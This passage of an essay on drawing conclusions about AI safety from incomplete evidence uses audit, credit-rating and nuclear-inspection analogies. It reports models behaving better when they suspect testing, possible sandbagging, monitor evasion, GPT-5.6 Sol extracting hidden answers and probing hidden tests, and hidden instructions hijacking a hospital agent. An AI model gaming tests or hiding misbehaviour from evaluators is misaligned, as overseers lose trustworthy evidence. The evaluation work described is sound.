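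The arithmetic was more useful for deciding what to investigate. One defeater was that new kinds of attack had gone unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. On the researchers' invented figures, disproving the first would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while disproving the second would raise it only to 20%. A team could reasonably investigate detection first even if it trusted none of the three percentages.

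Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less subjective. They had 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields, estimate probabilities and revise them after seeing the others' answers. The panel's estimates for seven of the template's eight defeaters fell between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar results. Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so this agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable but is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

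Residual doubt was also hard to assess. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies on detecting them after release. If detection may be slow, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the resulting risk, but nobody can estimate the damage from an unimagined attack. The researchers suggest putting more weight on showing that society could withstand and recover from such an attack.

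### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the case, such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model lacked them.

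*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, reports six outside reviewers' assessment of the argument. Each reviewer spent about one day a week on it for three months, or four months of full-time work in total. They relied on published material, including the safety case, the model card and DeepMind's safety framework. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. By contrast, METR could question Anthropic in private when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

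Much of what the reviewers wanted was missing from the published material:

- whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research
- what counts as "severe harm"
- whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and monitoring
- whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees
- which hazards DeepMind had identified, and how much remaining risk it had accepted
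- how confident DeepMind was in the main claim, and which parts it thought weakest

The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also found no argument against the possibility that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests.

To judge the evidence, the assessors asked how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

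| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model performs poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability it would need to cause severe harm | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on one puzzle, in which the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Among the five stealth tests, they found only two very informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself. In use, its instructions and stored memory might supply facts about its surroundings that it could not work out during a short test.

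The reviewers chose not to turn the grades into a probability because the inputs would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the results applied outside the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model lacks stealth and thinks a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with stealth would fail only 5% of the time, the failures raise the probability that stealth is absent to 95%. If it would fail half the time, perhaps on purpose, the probability rises only to 66%. The same test results can give either figure because nobody has measured how often a stealthy model would fail.

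They also declined to calculate confidence in the main claim, because Assurance 2.0 allows this only when the argument is sound and they had found unresolved defeaters.

Some of the reviewers' criticism deserves caution. Bloomfield helped create the method, and the reviewers criticize DeepMind for departing from rules it may never have meant to follow. They also applied the standard for a release decision, which would be harsh if the case was only research. To show that people under ordinary supervision can cause severe harm without stealth, they cite two software accidents. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, fits their definition of severe harm, but the Knight Capital trading error of 2012 cost more than $460 million, which is less than half their financial threshold.

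The reviewers' point about the gap between tests and use is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the method's rules or the accidents. They credit DeepMind with stating its argument and several of its weaknesses more openly than most developers do, which allowed outsiders to find the gap.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model also needs this kind of argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that frontier AI developers do not currently provide one.

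### Do the numbers deserve any trust?

The best-known case against calculating confidence in safety arguments comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017) examines methods that others had proposed, 12 in all according to slides by Rushby (2017). Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. The inventors usually offered one example with a plausible answer and did not run experiments or compare past scores with later outcomes. Some methods could also produce implausible results.

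Many practitioners are just as doubtful. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks, which link many probabilities in a diagram, and had found that experts could supply useful estimates for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid the criticism because assessors check an argument's logic before calculating confidence, and because the calculations are cautious. They accept that the final percentage means little by itself, and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument or to find weak points. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about implausible results, but not to the one about missing evidence, because a logical argument with cautious arithmetic may still produce scores unrelated to how often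 systems fail.

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) respond by letting an assessor enter confidence in vague words, which their system represents as "fuzzy sets", ranges with blurred edges. An 85% chance might then count partly as "high" and partly as "very high". The assessor also writes out the rules for combining these judgments, so that others can inspect them. This avoids false precision in the inputs, but they demonstrate the system on one worked example from the car industry, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

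The criticism is weaker against the simpler bounds, because they follow from the rules of probability and don't need experimental support. Five doubts of 5% give a combined doubt of at most 25%, and an agent that fails 2% of the time would be unlikely to pass 300 independent tests in a row. Assessors still need evidence that each doubt is actually 5% and that the tests are independent.

### When to report a number

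A bound is worth reporting when its inputs are counts and the assessor has assumed the worst about everything else. If the hospital will accept one wrong booking in 100, then 300 clean tests drawn at random from all the agent's work are enough evidence for the board. The 41% bound is also useful if the assessor explains that nearly all of it comes from the untested work, because the board can then see that it should pay for different tests rather than more of the same.

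When an input is a guess, such as the 80% chance that the engineer is right about the software changes, the assessor can instead calculate how high it would need to be. If the board wants at least 90% confidence that bookings stay correct, and she would be 95% confident given that the engineer is right, she can divide 0.90 by 0.95. The board would then have to be about 95% sure of the engineer's statement. Board members can discuss whether they are that sure and, if not, ask for the list of changes.

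When an estimate changes greatly with an assumption, reporting several figures is more honest than reporting one, and METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging them would hide the disagreement. Decimal places can also mislead, since "76.3% confident" looks like a measurement even when it was calculated from an 80% that somebody chose informally.

Calculation doesn't help with some gaps. The assessor has neither run tests on hidden instructions nor seen the vendor's results, so she can only say that the agent's failure rate is between 0% and 100%. She should write that she does not know the rate and leave out the percentages.

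## Qualifying a conclusion or declining to give one

The hospital's board still expects a verdict on the agent as a whole, even though the assessor cannot say how often hidden instructions would succeed. She can give a qualified conclusion, which states an exception for what she could not examine. If the evidence is too limited even for that, she can issue a disclaimer, a formal statement that she has reached no conclusion. Financial auditors have a rule for making the same choice when a company's records are incomplete.

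### The auditors' decision table

The rule is part of ISA 705, an international standard for auditing company accounts. Under the South African regulator's edition, IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence judges whether undetected errors could be material (large enough to matter to readers) and also pervasive. Errors are pervasive if they spread beyond particular parts of the accounts, or if they are confined to one part but could make up a substantial proportion of the whole. Errors in the accompanying explanations are also pervasive if readers need those explanations to understand the accounts.

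| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who gives an adverse opinion has found that the accounts as a whole are wrong. Accounts that receive a disclaimer may be perfectly good, because the auditor has made no such finding. The Irish regulator, IAASA, kept the same table in its May 2026 revision, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

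The four boxes would look like this at the hospital:

| Situation (invented) | Type | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets nine requirements, but staff cannot restore the previous day's schedule | Qualified, known fault | "The agent meets the requirements, except that staff cannot restore a schedule." |
| The agent obeys hidden instructions and opens any record they name | Adverse | "The agent does not meet the requirements." |
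| The agent meets nine requirements, and only a current load test is missing | Qualified, missing evidence | "The agent meets the requirements, except for the possible effects of heavy use, which we could not examine." |
| Four requirements are unanswered | Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion on whether the agent meets the requirements." |

The last row shows the assessor's actual case. Four requirements make up 40% of the list, and the agent's score could fall on either side of the pass mark. Her disclaimer must still mention the fault with restoring schedules, because ISA 705 requires an auditor who disclaims an opinion to describe any other problem that would have changed it.

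Counting the gaps is not always enough. Suppose three of the four answers arrive and all are good, leaving only the requirement about hidden instructions open. The agent then scores between 80% and 90% and passes either way, but calculating these bounds assumes that the ten requirements are independent. A hidden instruction might make the agent open records it does not need, cancel an appointment without asking, or hold back an urgent case. A failure on this requirement could therefore overturn several findings that the assessor has marked as met, so this single gap is pervasive and she should disclaim. She could give a qualified conclusion if the hospital limited the damage, for instance by taking bookings only through a form with fixed choices.

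### Steps before a disclaimer

Under ISA 705, a missing procedure does not count as a gap if the auditor can get enough evidence another way. Similarly, the hospital's assessor could run several hundred attacks of her own on the agent instead of waiting for the vendor's results.

If the company's managers cause the gap by restricting the audit after it has begun, the auditor asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them and looks for other evidence. If there is none and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows it and otherwise disclaims an opinion. An auditor who has almost finished may complete as much of the audit as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain the restriction and then withdraw.

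The cause of a gap in the evidence does not change the type of opinion an auditor gives. If the same evidence is missing, the type of opinion is the same whether a fire destroyed the records or a manager locked them away. However, if managers restricted access, the auditor may reconsider the risk of fraud and whether to keep the client. An AI assessor can likewise record a refused test as missing evidence and separately explain how much the refusal raises her suspicion.

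### Wording a qualification or a disclaimer

When evidence is missing, auditors qualify an opinion with the words "except for the possible effects of". IRBA rules out "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough. The hospital's board might read "The agent is safe, subject to load testing" as approval and assume the load testing is a formality.

In a disclaimer, the auditor states that they express no opinion and explains why. The auditor also writes that they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, since "we have audited" would suggest that they had finished the job. The hospital's version could be:

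> We were engaged to assess version 3.1 of the scheduling agent. We do not express a conclusion on whether it meets the hospital's ten requirements, because we could not obtain enough evidence on four of them. The vendor refused to share its tests on hidden instructions, gave no figure for incident notices and has not repeated its load test. Our own trial of waiting times was too small. Separately, we found that staff cannot restore the previous day's schedule.

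An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because that could make the whole look more credible than it is. This rule fits AI assessments less well. If the hospital's assessor followed it strictly, she would have to leave out her findings that five requirements were met.

But the figures in a set of accounts depend heavily on one another. An error in the value of stock changes the profit and the tax bill, whereas how quickly the vendor sends incident notices has no effect on whether the agent stops when staff switch it off. Even ISA 705 lets an auditor disclaim an opinion on a year's results while giving a clean one on the company's financial position, because the auditor has not disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole. So the assessor can reasonably list her five findings, as long as she puts them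 after the disclaimer and marks the ones a hidden instruction could invalidate.

### Credit ratings made without the company's help

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts, and they sometimes rate a borrower that never asked for it. European Union (2024) rules require the agency to show such a rating in a different colour and to state prominently whether the borrower took part and whether the agency had access to the borrower's accounts, management and internal documents. The rules do not require a lower rating when the borrower does not take part.

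AI indexes could easily do the same. For instance, the Future of Life Institute could use a different colour for xAI's 2026 grade to show that its experts had graded the company without its survey answers.

For every rating, the agency must state whether it is satisfied with the quality of the information and how far it has verified what the borrower supplied. It must also show how the rating depends on its main assumptions, with best-case and worst-case ratings.

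The agency must also refrain from issuing a rating, or withdraw an existing one, if reliable data are lacking or if a new type of financial product is so complex that the agency may be unable to rate it credibly. When it discontinues a rating, it must publish its full reasons. Frontier AI models have both problems, since each model is new and its developer holds most of the data.

The weakness of this duty is that the agency itself decides whether its rating would be credible, and it has a reason to say yes if it earns a fee for the rating. An assessor who hopes for another contract from the same developer has a similar incentive. The hospital can reduce the temptation by naming in advance the gaps that rule out a verdict, such as a lack of evidence about hidden instructions.

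### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In its regular reports on Iran in the early 2010s, it said it continued to verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material. It also said it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities, and therefore could not conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

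The IAEA thus gave a conclusion on the material its inspectors could check but declined to give one on the country as a whole. It did not report that undeclared material existed. The hospital's assessor could likewise write that the agent logs every change in the bookings she examined, and that she cannot give assurance about vendor tools she was not allowed to see.

Iran reduced IAEA inspectors' access in February 2021 and removed surveillance cameras in June 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The term means an unbroken record from one inspection to the next. Restoring the cameras would not show inspectors what Iran had built while the cameras were gone.

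Inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The estimate is still useful if it is reported with that date, because readers would otherwise take it for a current count.

AI assessors can lose continuity of knowledge too. If a developer deletes the logs of a training run or switches off a monitor for a week, better access the following year will not supply the missing records. An assessor who expects access later should therefore ask the developer now to keep the records.

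### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after preliminary testing. Anthropic had given it early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. According to a summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, the tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo declined because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. The summary warns readers not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

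The reasoning is sound if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because a badly misaligned model would then produce clean results about as often as a well-aligned one.

It is harder to say how strong this effect is in practice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 therefore misbehaved less when it suspected a test, but still did so fairly often.

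If Opus 4.6 reacted in the same way, Apollo's clean preliminary tests would be weak evidence against crude misalignment, and calling them no evidence would be slightly too strict. That was still the better choice, because nobody had measured the effect on Opus 4.6 in Apollo's tests, and many readers would have trusted a finding of "no egregious misalignment" far more than a few days of testing justified.

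AISI faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 but still reported a result. It tested an early version over three working days and found no case in which the model sabotaged safety research on its set of tasks. The model mentioned being tested less often than two earlier Claude models did, in 2.3% of interactions compared with about 11%. But it was better at recognising tests: when AISI showed it a test conversation and a real one, it identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% and 62% for the earlier models. AISI listed this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the small number of scenarios and the possibility that sabotage is very rare.

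AISI's statement works as a qualified conclusion because it covers one kind of behaviour on one set of tasks. Apollo had been asked about alignment risk in general, and its evidence was too narrow to support a conclusion about it. Before declining to give a conclusion, an assessor should check whether a narrower claim would still be useful to readers. If so, she can make that claim and decline to conclude anything about the rest.

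### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it built its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

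| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three figures come from the same test runs, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. At 2,000 working hours a year, the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

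METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which both suggested that the model was not far beyond existing ones. Auditors would recognise this approach of using other evidence when a procedure fails.

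It is debatable whether the other evidence was enough. The long-term trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has jumped ahead of it, and a true time horizon of 270 hours would have been such a jump. The benchmark scores are more relevant, but they came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. In METR's favour, fully automating AI research is a very high bar, and a model can be much better than expected without reaching it. METR's conclusion is probably right, but it deserves less confidence than one based on a successful measurement. An auditor would say it holds "except for the possible effects" of errors in OpenAI's scores.

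A shorter report might have given only the 11.3 hours produced by METR's usual rule. Because METR published all three figures, readers can see that the measurement failed, and they can reject METR's judgment about risk without disputing the test data.

### METR and Anthropic's survey

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

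Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would both have chosen that answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

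METR also found that the framing may have discouraged worrying answers. Employees read in the survey's opening line that the company would use it to rule a dangerous capability in or out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought the question was too narrow as well, because AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, and this could be dangerous well before AI could replace any researcher.

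Of the five employees who had at first given a more worrying answer, one never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic still included that person in its claim that "none" believed the model met the threshold, because they had clearly been answering something different. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer, so zero or one of the 16 thought the threshold might be met. The difference is small, but it leaves the claim of "none" unsupported.

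METR called the report's miscounted answer a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the issue from an updated version, assuming that Anthropic would correct the text, but still found the evidence inadequate. METR's overall finding therefore does not depend on the miscounted answer.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. METR writes that it would likely have disagreed without this evidence.

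METR kept these judgments separate by rating each of Anthropic's main claims on three questions: whether the company had presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. None of the four audit opinions covers a conclusion that is right but badly supported. This category is useful in AI assessments because the developer may use the same weak argument for its next model, when outside evidence is not yet available. In the hospital example, the assessor might learn from another hospital that version 3.1 works well on busy days. She could then accept that bookings stay correct and still record that the vendor's load test does not show this.

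### When a conclusion should expire

METR's reliance on months of public use also shows that the right conclusion can depend on when the assessment is made. Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers use the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until an auditor reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes.

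Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule, but Brundage and colleagues see two difficulties with applying it to AI. Developers update their systems far more often than manufacturers in other regulated industries do, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. If a vendor releases weekly updates and the rating covers only one exact version, the rating will expire every week and people will soon ignore it. The hospital could instead list the changes that would make the rating expire, such as a new underlying model, access to another type of record, or new code for bookings, and leave out minor ones such as a redesigned button.

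Dating an assessment is a simpler safeguard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March 2026, so readers can see that it does not cover a model trained in April. The European Union requires credit rating agencies to review their ratings at least once a year, and their ratings of governments at least every six months. If an agency changes its method, it must announce which ratings the change is likely to affect, place them under observation and review them within six months. Someone who assesses AI models could do the same after learning that models cheat on one of her standard tests, since the cheating puts every earlier score from that test in doubt.

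When a conclusion expires, the assessor should lower her confidence without changing the level of risk. Until someone tests the new version of the scheduling agent, the accurate label is "no current conclusion".

An assessor can also say in advance which findings would change her mind. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR then warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. That warning makes it harder to present a sudden fall in detected cheating as simply good news.

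### Reopening a rating when evidence arrives

In a disclaimer, the assessor should tell the developer what evidence would allow a conclusion. For models that recognise tests, Apollo Research asks for the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions with weaker safeguards, and access to the model's internal activity. It also asks to use any method the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo has an interest in asking, because more access would make its work easier. But Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, support the request. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, though it mentioned this in only 0.8%. An outsider who could read only the model's words would have missed most of these cases.

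The hospital's assessor can put her conditions in a table.

| What happens | What the assessor does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends a load test of version 3.1 | Checks the conditions of the test and grades the requirement again | The bounds move from 50–90% to 60–90% if the agent passed, or 50–80% if it failed |
| The vendor lets her read its tests on hidden instructions | Tries some of the attacks herself | If the agent fails, she also reopens the findings that an attack could undo |
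| The hospital runs a larger trial of waiting times | Compares the two groups of patients again | A finding for or against the agent, whatever the vendor does |
| The vendor releases version 4 with a new model | Marks all findings about the agent's behaviour as expired | No current conclusion until she repeats the main tests |

The assessor should treat late evidence with some caution because the vendor chooses when to send it. A vendor could run a load test five times and submit only the one good result. The assessor should ask how many times the vendor ran the test and request every result. She should also treat unwelcome evidence the same way as welcome evidence, so a complaint from another hospital can reopen a finding just as a new document from the vendor can.

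She should also keep the old version of her report available. METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April 2026. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, and the updated one covers the report with the changes METR expected. METR recommends the original to readers and promises a further review if the published changes materially affect its opinion, as METR (2026) had done for its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in March. If METR had published only the updated version, the miscounted survey answer would have disappeared from the record before Anthropic corrected it.

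### Can a company still claim that it was assessed?

A disclaimer can help a company look open. Anthropic's system card lists Apollo Research under "external testing", and a reader who saw only the table of contents could assume that Apollo had approved the model. Anthropic handled this fairly by printing Apollo's statement in full and describing the results as inconclusive. A less careful company could advertise its model as "tested by independent experts", which would be true but misleading.

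The auditors' phrase "engaged to audit" helps only those who read the report. A contract can also protect people who don't read it, by forbidding the vendor to mention the assessor without giving the assessor's conclusion. The European Union similarly bars rating agencies from using their regulator's name in a way that suggests the regulator endorses their ratings.

Disclosing a review before its result is known also helps. EU rating agencies must disclose every company and debt product submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the company never buys a final rating. This makes it harder for a company to try several agencies and reveal only the most favorable result. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report had some of the same protection. Anthropic could veto publication, but it let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so outsiders could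 have asked why if the review had never appeared.

An assessor could also withdraw, which leaves the company with no report to advertise. But if she can't explain why, the public learns nothing about the gap. Withdrawal therefore makes sense when a company is obstructing the work, and only if the assessor's contract lets her publish the reason.

Whoever uses the rating can apply the most effective remedy, which is to require a favourable conclusion. If the hospital's purchasing rule requires only "an independent assessment", a disclaimer satisfies it.

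Under this stricter rule, developers may refuse access when an inconclusive result could block a sale, or press the assessor to write a mild qualification when she should disclaim. The rule could also penalize a vendor for something it did not cause, such as the hospital's trial of only twenty bookings. The hospital can address this by paying for the larger trial itself and recording a disclaimer as "not yet passed". The vendor can then say that the hospital assessed its agent, but it will not make the sale until somebody supplies the missing evidence.
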